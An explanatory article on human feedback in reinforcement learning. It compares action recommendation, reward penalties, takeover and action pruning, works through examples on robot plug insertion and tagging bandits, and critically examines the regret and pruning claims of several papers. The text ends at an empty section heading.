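# Action recommendation as human feedback to a learning agent

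## How an expert can advise a learner through its actions

Action recommendation is a form of human feedback in machine learning. An expert watches an agent learn a task and names one or more actions for the situation it is in. The agent can be a robot arm, a program that selects news articles, or a character in a computer game. Sometimes the agent must take a recommended action, and sometimes it can choose a different one. The expert can also influence the agent's choice by forbidding certain actions or by temporarily taking control.

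These methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists action advice among the ways an expert can take part in training, along with scoring the agent's behaviour, stating preferences between actions, demonstrating the task and disallowing actions.

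### The learning loop

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including picking up a plug and pushing it into a socket. The control software receives pictures from three cameras, two of them on the wrist, along with the speed of the gripper, the forces on it and how far it is open. Ten times a second, it turns these inputs into a movement command. After each step, the software receives a reward, which is a positive number when the plug is in and a penalty otherwise. A second process runs alongside and uses the record of these steps to adjust the software, making movements that led to success more likely. Training began with 20 successful human demonstrations per task, and people corrected the arm as it practised. The arm reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task.

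An agent of this kind is an online learner, meaning that it improves its behaviour from the results of its actions as it takes them. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Policies are often probabilistic. For example, with the plug just above the socket, the arm might push down 70% of the time, shift left 20% of the time and rotate 10% of the time. The agent varies its actions partly to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out what they yield. Exploration is slow and can be dangerous on a physical machine, and human advice is useful largely because it can reduce the exploration needed.

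Each movement of the arm changes the situation it faces next. If it tilts the plug, the next step starts from a tilted plug. A learning problem with this property is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has five parts: the possible situations (or states), the possible actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away is worth about 73% of an immediate one.

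A contextual bandit is a simpler problem. For example, a machine might receive plugs of different shapes, one at a time, and choose one of four preset grips based on the plug's shape. It then gets feedback on whether that grip worked, but not on whether the other three would have, and its choice doesn't affect which plug arrives next.

The usual yardstick for a bandit learner is regret, the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best action. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, write it as the expected sum, over all rounds t, of

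r_t(π\*(s_t)) − r_t(a_t)

where s_t is the situation, a_t the action the learner took and π\* the best possible policy. If the best grip for a certain shape works 90% of the time and the machine keeps using one that works 60% of the time, it loses 0.3 per plug on average, or 30 successes in a hundred plugs.

How much a learner can take from an action that somebody else chose depends on the way it updates. On-policy learning uses only actions that the current policy chose. Off-policy learning can also use actions chosen by someone else. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out a standard algorithm of each type. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and both correct it a little after every step. Q-learning, which is off-policy, uses the rule

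Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, α is the size of the correction, and the maximum is taken over all actions available in s′. SARSA, which is on-policy, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually selects next.

An invented example shows how Q-learning and SARSA differ. A robot arm moves a plug sideways and receives a reward of −1. The agent had estimated the value of that movement at 2. In the new position, the best available movement has a value of 5, but the agent is exploring and picks one with a value of 1. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, Q-learning raises the old estimate to 2.75, while SARSA lowers it to 0.95. SARSA evaluates the agent's current behaviour, including its mistakes, so steps that an expert chose do not fit its estimates. Q-learning estimates the value of the best behaviour, so it can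 learn from a step no matter who chose it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, chose an off-policy algorithm for HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms with the help of human corrections.

### Where a person can enter the loop

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) proposes a general framework for human involvement, in which a "protocol program" sits between the agent and its environment. The situation and the reward pass through the program before reaching the agent, and the agent's action passes through it before reaching the environment. The program can consult a person about any of these, and the person may leave it unchanged or alter it.

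Several familiar arrangements then take only a line or two of code. In ordinary learning, the program passes the situation and reward to the agent and outputs the action the agent returns. When the human expert is in control, the program passes them to the expert instead and outputs the expert's action. In reward manipulation, which covers any feedback where the expert changes the agent's reward without overriding its action, the expert first replaces the reward and the agent then chooses its action as usual.

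With the plug, the three points of entry look like this:

- What the agent observes. *HiL-ResRL* (2026), in its account of a similar task, points out that the robot's base camera may fail to show that the plug is not fully in, while a person can judge this accurately. The person could feed that fact to the agent as an extra input.
- The action it sends out. The person can stop a push that would jam the plug, or steer the gripper by hand.
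- The reward it receives. In *HiL-ResRL* the operator can declare an immediate failure when the robot reaches a dangerous or deadlocked state that steering can no longer repair.

A person can also use several entries at once, which gives seven combinations in all. In *Res-HIL* (2026), for example, the operator's corrections replace the robot's actions, and the moments when the operator steps in also shape the reward.

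The person in this scheme does not need to know how the agent learns, and the same protocol works with any learning algorithm. But this also means that the agent cannot ask the questions whose answers would help it most, and the person cannot tailor the advice to what the agent already gets right. Abel and colleagues used programs in place of people in their experiments, because a real person would have had too much work and would have slowed training down. Their scheme describes where people can influence a learner, but the experiments do not show how well people do it.

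### From takeover to advice

At the action entry, an expert's word can weigh more or less. The table orders the main forms from most to least binding.

| Form | What the expert does | What the learner may still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Moves the gripper by hand | Nothing, until the expert lets go |
| Forbidden actions (action pruning) | Rules out pushing while the plug is tilted | Any movement except that push |
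| Recommended set | Names "shift left" and "rotate" as acceptable | One of the two |
| Advice it may refuse | Suggests "shift left" | Any movement |

Takeover is the usual form of action advice in robotics. In HIL-SERL, the operator takes control from the policy by moving a hand controller. In the ReF-HIL work, Luo and colleagues distinguish a brief correction, after which the arm continues on its own, from control that lasts until the plug is in, and they call only the second a "takeover". Both count as takeover in the wider sense used in the table, because the expert's action replaces the agent's for one or more steps.

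The two middle rows of the table, forbidding actions and recommending a set of them, are similar. If there are ten possible movements, telling the learner to choose between two is the same as forbidding the other eight. But the expert has to recognise bad actions to forbid them and know good ones to recommend them. Enforcement usually differs too. A protocol program can block a forbidden action from outside, whatever the agent does, while a recommended set often relies on the learner's own code. Seraj and colleagues assume that the learner always accepts the set and then picks from it uniformly at random. Recommended sets are lower in the table because of this reliance, even though a set containing a single action leaves the learner less choice than a ban would.

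Najar and Chetouani use the word "guidance" for suggesting a limited set of actions and "instruction" for suggesting just one. They describe an instructed robot as free to carry out the action or not. They also describe a method from 2004 in which the robot executes a weighted mixture of two movements, k times its own plus (1 − k) times the supervisor's. At k = 0 the supervisor takes over completely, and at k = 1 the supervisor has no influence on the movement. Mixing makes sense for movements, where halfway between two actions is also an action, but not for a choice between four grips.

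### Information about an action and control over it

When an operator shifts a plug to the left, the operator controls the plug's movement and may also give the learner information, in the form of evidence that left was the right direction. Direct control is the expert's power to choose which action is carried out, before it takes effect. In many systems, control and information do not come together.

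An expert can control what an agent does while passing on very little information. In what Najar and Chetouani call decision biasing, the agent carries out the suggested action but doesn't record in its policy or estimates that an expert recommended it. It learns only from the reward that follows, as it would from an action of its own. If the shift to the left earns no visible reward for the next twenty steps, the expert's knowledge may have little effect on later behaviour. An emergency stop is a more extreme case, because it completely determines what the arm does next without indicating what the arm should have done.

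An expert can also inform a learner without controlling its actions. If the expert says "left" while the arm goes right, the learner can still use the advice to adjust its policy or its estimates. The expert can even give the advice afterward, as a correction that names the better action. Control, however, has to come before the action takes effect. Nobody can approve each movement of an arm that receives ten commands a second, so operators watch and step in when something starts to go wrong.

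How much information a plain takeover provides depends on what the system records. The ReF-HIL system marks every step as human or autonomous. It also lowers the estimated value of up to ten of the arm's own steps just before an intervention, relative to a reference action learned from successful human examples. The operator's decision to step in therefore counts as a judgement on what the arm was doing. Luo and colleagues contrast this with HIL-SERL, which they describe as storing the corrections as further examples without explicitly using that judgement.

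The distinction also shows a limit of the "exploration-control spectrum", on which Najar and Chetouani arrange teaching methods from fully autonomous learning to demonstration. In their scheme, signals closer to demonstration give the learner more information about the best policy and the teacher more control over learning. This fits most of their examples, but an emergency stop has no natural place on the spectrum. They do separate information from control when they compare instructions with demonstrations, since only a teacher who demonstrates decides how the task is executed.

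Control and information do not guarantee that the expert is right. A mistaken takeover still moves the plug, and the ReF-HIL design explicitly allows for human actions that are not the best available.

### Origins

In 1959, John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that people could instruct by telling it things, and by 1981 a card-playing program could work from rules and heuristics that people had written for it. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. An observer watches the learner and occasionally makes a suggestion, written as a short program in a simple language. The system inserts this program into the function the agent uses to value its options, and later experience refines it. Good advice raised the expected reward at whatever stage of training it was given. *Reinforcement Learning with Human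 Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) studied how people teach when they can only give rewards. People used rewards both to judge what a simulated robot had just done and to steer what it would do next, but learning algorithms don't treat rewards as guidance about future actions. The researchers modified the robot to accept guidance, and in a second study its learning improved significantly on several measures.

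### The claim that control decides

Seraj and colleagues write that action recommendation is useful in applications where an expert can directly control the agent's actions. Where the expert cannot influence the actions directly, they consider reward manipulation more beneficial. Their form of reward manipulation adds a fixed penalty whenever the learner picks an action outside the expert's recommended set. Both methods therefore use the same kind of expert knowledge, but at different points in the learning loop.

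This is plausible as a rule of thumb, since someone or something must make the learner follow a binding recommendation. But the paper gives no example of an application of either kind. Its experiments use labelled datasets and a simulated expert, and they do not provide an example either, because a simulation can deliver a recommendation as easily as a penalty.

The rule also omits advice that the learner may refuse, which an expert without control could still offer. Seraj and colleagues exclude this option by assuming that the learner always accepts, which makes control part of their definition of recommendation. Even when the expert has control, recommendation is not necessarily the better way to use it. An operator with a hand on the robot's controls could let the arm make its mistake and penalise it afterwards. Which teaches more depends on what the learner does with the signal and on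 the expert's accuracy, usually written q, the probability that the advice is correct.

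## Recommended actions against reward penalties in a contextual bandit

The binding recommendations and the penalties that Seraj and colleagues compared expose the learner to different risks, even though both seem to teach it the same thing.

### One round under each method

A program that tags web pages might face a contextual bandit problem. For each page, it picks one of 100 tags and receives a reward of 1 if the tag is correct and 0 if it is not. Two of the tags might be correct for a given page, such as "bread" and "baking".

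A round then goes as follows:

1. The learner sees the page and calculates a probability for each tag.
2. If the probabilities are concentrated on a few tags, the learner picks one on its own. If they are widely spread, which means that the learner is unsure, it asks the expert.
3. The expert names a recommended set of tags.
4. Under action recommendation, the learner draws one tag from the set, with equal chances for each, and receives the true reward. Under reward manipulation, it draws a tag from its own probabilities, and the expert subtracts a fixed penalty from its reward if that tag is outside the set.
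5. The learner updates its policy.

With A for the recommended set, P for the size of the penalty and r(s, a) for the true reward of action a in situation s, step 4 becomes:

- Recommendation: a is drawn uniformly from A, and the learner receives r(s, a).
- Reward manipulation: a is drawn from the policy, and the learner receives r(s, a) if a is in A and r(s, a) − P if it is not.

A penalty leaves the wrong tag on the page, so any benefit has to come later, through better choices on other pages.

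### What obeying the expert is worth

Suppose the expert names both correct tags with probability q = 0.8 and otherwise names two tags at random. These figures and the calculations based on them are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

A learner that obeys picks a correct tag with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.804

The second term accounts for random tags being correct 2% of the time. An untrained learner that picks at random also succeeds 2% of the time, so following the recommendations makes it about forty times as successful.

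Recommending an action also gives the learner much more to learn from. A learner that picks tags at random needs 50 pages on average to find its first correct one, and each failure rules out only one tag in a hundred. A learner that follows the recommendations will usually have its first success on the first or second page.

The advantage shrinks as the learner improves, and disappears once the learner can pick a correct tag 80.4% of the time by itself. Above that, the learner does better without the expert. At 90%, for example, it would get about 10 fewer correct tags in every hundred advised pages by following the advice.

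The benefit of a binding recommendation depends partly on which pages the learner asks for advice on, because its success rate on those pages may be well below its average. For example, a learner might be right on 90% of all pages but on only half of those it is unsure about. Obeying recommendations on the unsure pages would still raise its success there from 50% to about 80%.

Because the learner must obey the expert, it also cannot use what it already knows to catch a mistake. If the expert recommends "football" and "tax" for the page about bread, one of those tags goes on the page. A learner that could refuse might compare the recommendation with its own estimates and ignore it.

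### What a penalty adds

If a perfect expert names every correct tag, a penalty gives the learner no new information in this example, because it arrives exactly when the true reward is 0. The penalty widens the gap between a correct tag, which still earns 1, and a wrong tag, which earns −P instead of 0, but the learner could already tell them apart. A recommendation from the same expert shows the learner a correct tag it might otherwise have taken a long time to find.

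Penalties can help more when the ordinary reward is delayed or noisy. A doctor may recognise a poor choice of treatment months before the patient's condition shows it, and could penalise that choice at once. Datasets with fixed labels provide an immediate, error-free reward for every correct choice, so tests on them are unlikely to show this advantage.

An imperfect expert can do active harm with penalties. Suppose the expert judges each tag separately and is wrong with probability 1 − q, whether the tag is correct or not. A correct tag then earns 1 − (1 − q)P on average and a wrong one earns −qP. The difference between them is

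1 + (2q − 1)P

At q = 0.8 and P = 1, the learner's reward for the correct tag exceeds its reward for a wrong one by 1.6, compared with a gap of 1 in the true reward. At q = 0.5, the gap stays at 1 whatever the size of the penalty, and the penalties only add noise. At q = 0.2, the gap is 1 − 0.6P, which turns negative once P exceeds about 1.67. The learner then receives more reward for wrong tags than for correct ones, so more training on such pages would make it worse.

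This reversal depends on the kind of mistake the expert makes. If a mistaken expert names two tags at random, as in the earlier example, both correct and wrong tags nearly always fall outside the set and incur the penalty equally often. The gap is then 1 + qP, which is never below 1, so such an expert may be useless but doesn't steer the learner towards wrong tags.

The kind of mistake matters even more for recommendations. An expert who judges each of the 100 tags separately, with 80% accuracy, will recommend on average 1.6 of the 2 correct tags and 19.6 of the 98 wrong ones. A learner that draws from this set picks a correct tag only about 8% of the time. Even if the expert were 95% accurate per tag, the learner would pick a correct one only about 30% of the time. The table compares the two kinds of mistake for a penalty of 2.

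| Accuracy q | Success when obeying: random sets | Success when obeying: tag-by-tag mistakes | Penalty gap: random sets | Penalty gap: tag-by-tag mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 0.5% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 8% | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The expert in the bottom row who makes tag-by-tag mistakes gives good penalties but poor recommended sets. Someone who can usually tell whether a given tag fits may still be unable to pick the two right ones out of a hundred. Predicting which method will work better therefore requires knowing whether an expert's accuracy was measured on complete recommendations or on judgements of single actions.

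### The regret bound

Seraj and colleagues also give a regret bound, a mathematical guarantee that the learner's regret after T rounds will stay below a certain amount. This bound appears to be too low for binding recommendations.

Let p be the share of rounds in which the learner receives advice, so that there are pT advised rounds. In their model the expert is wrong in a fraction 1 − q of these. The learner has to obey and nearly always loses the full reward of 1 when that happens. The advised rounds therefore cost it about

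pT(1 − q)

The learner cannot reduce this loss by learning, since it isn't allowed to refuse. It also cannot make up the loss in other rounds, because each round's regret is measured against the best possible action and so is never negative. But the bound divides this loss by roughly log T.

If an expert gives advice in 30% of 10,000 rounds and is right 80% of the time, the expert advises in 3,000 rounds and makes about 600 mistakes. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the bound is around 65. Bounds of this kind usually omit a constant factor, and a factor of ten would cover the difference here. But the ratio of mistakes to the bound rises from about 9 at 10,000 rounds to about 14 at a million and keeps growing, so no fixed constant is enough.

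The average loss per round also shows the problem with the bound, which implies that this average shrinks towards zero over time. A learner that must obey the expert on 30% of pages, when the expert is wrong on 20% of those, will keep losing about 6 correct tags per hundred pages however long it trains.

Because p is the share of advised rounds over the whole run, it already includes any decline in the number of questions as the learner becomes more confident. Pointing to that decline therefore doesn't help defend the bound, and dividing by log T would count it twice.

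A bound for a similar learner supports this reading. Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, studied a contextual bandit in which the learner makes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the reward for the action it favours. If the two differ by at least a threshold Δ, an expert chooses the action instead. Their bound on regret has one term for the rounds the learner plays alone and another for the advised rounds:

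Q × c(α)

Q is the number of times the learner asks, and c(α) is a limit on the expert's average loss per choice. For a fixed threshold, Q grows only in proportion to log T. The logarithm comes from how rarely the learner asks, since the limit on loss per question does not shrink. The proof also requires the learner to treat the expert's choices as evidence about which actions are good. Otherwise, as Su and colleagues point out, the learner might remain uncertain and keep asking indefinitely.

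The parameter α measures how rational the expert is. The probability that the expert chooses an action is proportional to exp(α × its expected reward), so the choice is random at α = 0, and the expert chooses the best action more often as α grows, approaching 100% of the time. If one action is worth 1 and two others are worth nothing, an expert with α = 1 picks the best one 58% of the time and loses an average of 0.42 in reward per choice. With α = 5, the expert picks it about 99% of the time.

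In this model, an expert often confuses two actions of similar value but rarely makes a very costly mistake. With only a single accuracy q, a slightly worse action and a disastrous one can be equally likely.

Su and colleagues then compared their learner with LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm that works without an expert. LinUCB predicts rewards as a weighted sum of the situation's features and picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. With a suitable threshold, asking the expert gives a guarantee no worse than LinUCB's if c(α) is at most of the order of d/√T, where d is the number of weights to learn and T is the length of the run. If the run is a hundred times as long, the expert's average loss must therefore be a tenth as large. An autonomous learner loses reward to exploration mainly at the start, so the longer the run, the smaller the benefit of an expert's early help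 compared with the loss from the expert's mistakes.

Their experiments included an artificial problem with three actions and a noisy expert (α = 1), where they tested two versions of the learner that let the expert choose the action in some rounds. One version saw only the expert's choice, and the other also saw the resulting reward. Averaged over five runs of about 300 rounds, both earned less in total than LinUCB. Both had learned well, since their own choices eventually earned about as much as those of the best linear model chosen in hindsight, but they lost reward in the rounds when they followed the expert.

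Unlike LinUCB, neither version went through a period of very low or negative average reward when acting on its own. Where a single bad action could injure someone, avoiding such a period might be worth a lower total reward.

The total reward also improved with a better expert. For two medical datasets, the expert gave the correct label. On the heart disease dataset, the version that saw only the expert's choices earned more than the best linear classifier chosen in hindsight, partly because the expert's correct choices counted towards that version's total. LinUCB did badly on the medical data, but its assumption that rewards are a weighted sum of the features did not hold there, so the lack of an expert does not fully explain its poor result.

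### Data and learners

Seraj and colleagues tested their two methods on three datasets. Bibtex contains tagged bibliography entries, Delicious contains tagged web bookmarks, and Media Mill contains video clips labelled by what they show. Each item can have several correct labels.

To turn such a dataset into a bandit problem, a program shows the learner one item at a time and treats each label as an action. The reward is 1 if the learner picks a correct label. The expert is also simulated, so experimenters can set its accuracy exactly and run far more rounds than a person could sit through. Unlike a person, however, a simulated expert doesn't get tired or make more mistakes on the items that people find hard.

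The researchers adapted their bandit code from *Adapting multi-armed bandits policies to contextual bandits scenarios* (Cortes, 2018), which used the same three datasets. Cortes recommends comparing every learner with a simple rule that ignores the item and always picks the label with the highest average reward. The next table uses his description of the data. The success rate of random choice and the last column are calculated from his figures, assuming that a mistaken expert recommends labels at random.

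| Dataset | Labels | Correct labels per item | Success of random choice | Success of always picking the most common label | Accuracy q needed for obeying to do better than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bibtex | 159 | 2.4 | 1.5% | 14% | 13% |
| Delicious | 983 | 19.0 | 1.9% | 40% | 39% |
| Media Mill | 101 | 4.4 | 4.3% | 77% | 76% |

The same expert can be very helpful on one dataset and harmful on another. On Bibtex, following an expert who is right 20% of the time is better than always choosing the most common label. On Media Mill, following an expert who is right 60% of the time is worse than always choosing the most common label, because a few labels apply to most of the clips. When Cortes removed the five most common labels from Media Mill, the share of clips with the most common remaining label fell to about 18%.

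Learning algorithms don't always beat the simple rule. Cortes found that none of his learners beat it when they updated their classifiers in small batches, although many did when they retrained on all the data so far. A comparison between two kinds of feedback is hard to interpret if neither learner beats a constant choice.

The data also limit how far the findings extend, mainly because of the kind of decision involved. Picking a tag for a bookmark has an immediate, certain result and no later consequences, unlike most decisions for which one would want an expert present. The dataset, Bibtex, is also small. *The Extreme Classification Repository*, a collection of datasets for problems with very many labels, now describes it as "tiny" and lists it among its legacy datasets.

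Four of the six learners adjust the probabilities of their actions directly: REINFORCE, actor-critic, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a version of PPO with a memory. PPO is a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The other two, LinUCB and bootstrapped Thompson sampling, estimate the reward of each action and use the uncertainty in those estimates to choose what to explore.

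The two baselines were TAMER, which learns from a person's scores of its behaviour, and EE-Net, which uses one neural network to predict rewards and another to estimate how much it might gain by exploring. These baselines help to show whether expert feedback improves on existing methods, but choosing between recommendations and penalties requires comparing the two kinds of feedback directly, using the same learner and an equally accurate expert.

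### Results

Seraj and colleagues report significant improvements from a small amount of feedback, even with imperfect experts. They also conclude that recommendation works better when the expert is good, but their results for PPO on Delicious only weakly support that conclusion. The table shows regret, so lower numbers are better.

| Expert accuracy q | Regret with recommendation | Regret with penalties |
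|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 111 | 101 |
| 0.4 | 134 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 175 | 127 |
| 0.8 | 137 | 140 |

Penalties led to lower regret than recommendation at the three lower levels of accuracy. At q = 0.6, where the expert is right more often than not, regret was 38% higher with recommendation. Recommendation had lower regret only at q = 0.8, by 3 points, or about 2%. The order changes in the direction the researchers describe, but such a small difference at a single level of accuracy is little evidence for a general rule.

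Surprisingly, with both methods, the learner had more regret when its expert was right 80% of the time than when it was right 20% of the time. With penalties, regret rose with each increase in accuracy, while with recommendation it rose up to an accuracy of q = 0.6 and then fell, but stayed above its starting level.

For recommendation, the direct effect of advice would produce the opposite result. If mistaken recommendations are random, a learner that follows the advice on Delicious should pick a correct label on about 22% of advised items at q = 0.2 and about 80% at q = 0.8. Each advised item should therefore add about a quarter as much regret with the better expert (q = 0.8). Either something else must have outweighed this effect, or the regret figures must exclude it.

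The regret figures in the table may leave out the reward the learner gained or lost by obeying the expert. This would happen if the researchers measured regret while the learner was acting without the expert, which is possible because the published code has a setting for how often to run separate evaluations. The table would then show only what the learner had learned from the advice, and would give little evidence about whether an expert should choose the actions during training.

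The amount of advice could also have differed between experts. Since the learner asks only when it is unsure, a more accurate expert might make it confident sooner and so be asked fewer questions. The rows of the table would then compare experts who differ in both accuracy and how much advice they gave. The two columns have the same problem, because recommendations and penalties may affect the learner's confidence differently. Recommendations also complicate training with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, because it has to learn from actions its policy did not choose.

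Seraj and colleagues discuss the effect of poor experts in two places and give conflicting explanations. Wrong recommendations could plausibly help or hurt. A wrong recommendation makes the learner try a label it would otherwise have ignored, which could help if the learner had settled too early on a few common labels. But it also uses up a round on a label that is probably wrong, when the learner might have found a better one itself. Which effect is stronger could depend on the dataset and the stage of training, and an average over a whole run would hide any shift between them.

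The paper's appendix makes the results even harder to interpret. It gives rewards for all six learners on the three datasets, at accuracies from 0.3 to 0.9. For a fixed set of items, the method with the higher reward should have the lower regret. But for PPO on Delicious, recommendation led to higher rewards than penalties did at every accuracy level, including those where the regret table suggests the opposite.

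The two sets of figures may come from different runs or settings. The researchers tried several thresholds for how unsure the learner has to be before it asks, and a different threshold would change the amount of advice. The reward figures for the penalty method may also include the penalties themselves, which would make the method look worse even if the learner had chosen equally good labels. Either explanation would be easy to test with the original records. Until someone does, we can't conclude from the regret table that penalties are better with poor experts, or from the appendix that recommendation is always better.

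### The code and what it leaves open

Seraj and colleagues posted the paper on 12 February 2025 and do not seem to have revised it since. The code is public in Borealis AI's *CBHF*, a small repository with three commits and no releases. Users can select the dataset, learner, feedback type and expert accuracy, so they should be able to repeat the main comparison.

The program can also ask the expert at fixed intervals instead of waiting until the learner is unsure, which would help to separate effects that the published results mix together. Recommendations and penalties would then arrive equally often, as would advice from good and poor experts. If regret still rose with the expert's accuracy, differences in the amount of advice could not be the reason.

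The size of the penalty is harder to examine because Borealis AI doesn't list it as an option, so a user would probably have to edit the code to change it. In the tagging example, with tag-by-tag mistakes and q = 0.2, the correct tag stays ahead with a penalty of 1, but the wrong one moves ahead with a penalty of 2. So a test at one fixed size can't show whether penalties in general are better or worse than recommendations.

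The instructions also say an example command uses an uncertainty threshold of 5, but the command sets it to 2.5. On Bibtex, which has 159 labels, the highest possible uncertainty is about 5.1, reached when the learner considers all labels equally likely. A threshold of 5 would therefore restrict advice to moments when the learner has almost no preference, while 2.5 would allow it even when the learner has narrowed the choice to the equivalent of 13 equally likely labels. Anyone repeating the study would need to know which threshold produced the published figures.

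## Forbidding actions and restricting the choice

Forbidding an action takes less expertise than recommending one. Without knowing the quickest way to insert a plug, a person watching a robot arm can see that pushing the plug hard against the rim will break it. But a wrong ban can permanently prevent the learner from taking the best action.

### When the learner tries a forbidden action

In the pruning protocol of Abel and colleagues, the protocol program checks each action the agent proposes against a list of actions forbidden in that situation. If the action is on the list, the program blocks it from reaching the environment and returns the same situation to the agent with a very low reward. The agent then chooses again until it proposes an allowed action.

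Their example is a small grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, a person blocks the move, so the agent stays on its square and receives a reward of −200 or less. This makes it less likely to try that step again. The agent cannot tell that a person intervened, because an electrified wall in the same place would produce the same experience.

This works only if the penalty for each blocked attempt is large enough. Suppose, for example, that the best allowed course of action from some situation has a return of −10, and that γ is 0.9. If each blocked attempt gives a reward of −0.5, repeating it forever gives a return of −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, so the agent will learn to stand still and keep proposing the forbidden action. The penalty must be more than 1 per attempt to prevent this.

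The expert can watch the agent and block actions as they come up, instead of writing the whole list of forbidden actions in advance. The program stores each block and repeats it automatically. In a small grid, the expert can stop watching after the agent has tried every catastrophic action once.

### How much an imperfect expert can forbid

An expert may know roughly what each action is worth without knowing exactly. Abel and colleagues write the expert's estimates as Q_H(s, a) and assume that none of them is off by more than β. Their rule keeps every action for which

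Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

and forbids the rest. If β = 1 and the estimates for three actions are 10, 8.5 and 7, the threshold is 8. The rule keeps the first two actions and forbids the third.

The third action's true value is at most 8 and the first's is at least 9, so the third cannot be the best. The second could be the best, because its true value might be 9.5 while the first's is 9. The rule never removes the best action as long as β is correct. But if the expert's errors can be as large as 2, the third action might be worth 9 and the first only 8, and the rule might then forbid the best action.

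The rule also limits how bad an allowed action can be. An action estimated at exactly 8 would stay allowed, even though its true value might be 7, and the action estimated at 10 might be worth 11. The largest possible mistake is therefore 4, or 4β.

Abel and colleagues claim more than this. They state that the value of the agent's whole policy never falls more than 4β below the best possible value, but their proof only compares single actions and assumes that the agent behaves perfectly afterwards. An agent that makes the worst allowed mistake at every step can lose

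4β + 4βγ + 4βγ² + … = 4β/(1 − γ)

With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss can reach 40, which is ten times the claimed limit.

The full loss can occur even in a problem with one situation and two actions. Action A earns 4, action B earns 0, and neither changes the situation. Always choosing A is worth 40, while choosing B once and A afterward is worth 36. An expert whose estimates are off by β = 1 might estimate these values as 39 and 37. The estimates differ by 2β, so the rule allows both actions. An agent that always picks B earns nothing, although the claimed guarantee is at least 36.

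The rule still leaves A available, so the agent can learn to prefer it. Until then, pruning protects the agent much less than the guarantee suggests, especially when γ is close to 1.

### Catcher and Taxi

Abel and colleagues tested pruning on two simple tasks. They used programs in place of people, and the programs knew exactly which actions to block, so the results show how much pruning helps when it contains no mistakes.

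The first task was Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong. The researchers added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. One group of agents could break the limit and receive the penalty, while a program stopped the other group from breaking it. After 400,000 actions, the two groups performed similarly on average. Over the whole run, though, the total reward of the unrestricted group was about five times worse, because those agents received the penalty many times before they learned to respect the limit.

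In the second task, a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid had to pick up a passenger and take them to their destination. The program blocked any attempt to drop the passenger elsewhere, which made a large part of the problem unreachable. This pruning helped a Q-learning agent and helped R-MAX even more. R-MAX is an algorithm that assumes untested actions are highly rewarding, so it probably gained more from having fewer actions to test. With pruning, R-MAX effectively solved the task within a small number of episodes (complete attempts at the task).

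### Masks, shields and explanations

More recent systems differ in how much information the learner gets about a ban. An action mask sets a forbidden action's probability to zero before the learner chooses, so the learner never proposes it. If a policy gives 50% to a push, 30% to a shift and 20% to a rotation, masking the push leaves 60% for the shift and 40% for the rotation. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) contrasts masking with shielding, which monitors the agent's actions and corrects them only when they break a rule. The paper uses masks to plan assembly lines, where so many constraints apply that a learner without a mask could waste much of its training on impossible actions.

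A person can write a mask by hand, or a program can learn one, according to *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), which studies the reverse case, where an AI system narrows a person's options. A program can also derive a mask from an example. In *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026), an algorithm extracts patterns from an existing game level and works out which of them are allowed in each position of a new level, and the learner chooses only among those.

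The mask also keeps forbidden actions out of the learner's updates. This avoids wasted training, but the learner may discover nothing about why it should avoid those actions. If someone later removes the mask, nothing in the learner's training discourages it from choosing them, whereas an agent trained with the pruning protocol has at least received a bad reward for doing so.

*VAM* (2026), a case study on chess, includes the list of allowed moves in what the learner observes. A move outside the list brings a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. As the penalty grows towards infinity, the best policy gives forbidden moves a probability of zero, as a mask would. Until learning is finished, though, the learner can still make forbidden moves and is penalised only afterwards, however large the penalty, whereas a mask prevents such moves from the first step. This difference is very important on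 a physical machine, though not in practice chess.

For continuous movements, a shield can change an unsafe action into a safe one instead of rejecting it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the critic, the part of the learner that estimates the value of actions, should then learn from the action actually carried out. If the learner selects a 10 cm push and the shield shortens it to 2 cm, a critic that learned from the 10 cm push would credit it with any success of the shorter one and come to favour it.

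A ban can also come with a reason. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a language model that serves as a guardrail for AI agents that operate computers. The guardrail checks each proposed action against the user's instruction and the current screen. If it classifies the action as unsafe or unrelated to the task, the system blocks the action, and the agent receives a short written explanation and proposes another action from the same state. The procedure closely resembles pruning, except that the agent receives an explanation, which can describe what was wrong with the action, instead of a bad reward.

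All of these methods need something that can recognise a forbidden action before the agent takes it. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives the example of civil engineering, where each action refines a design and checking whether the result meets the project's requirements may take extensive simulations. When nobody can compute the mask in advance, the usual fallback is to penalise invalid actions. The paper studies how to learn the mask instead.

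### From a human overseer to a classifier

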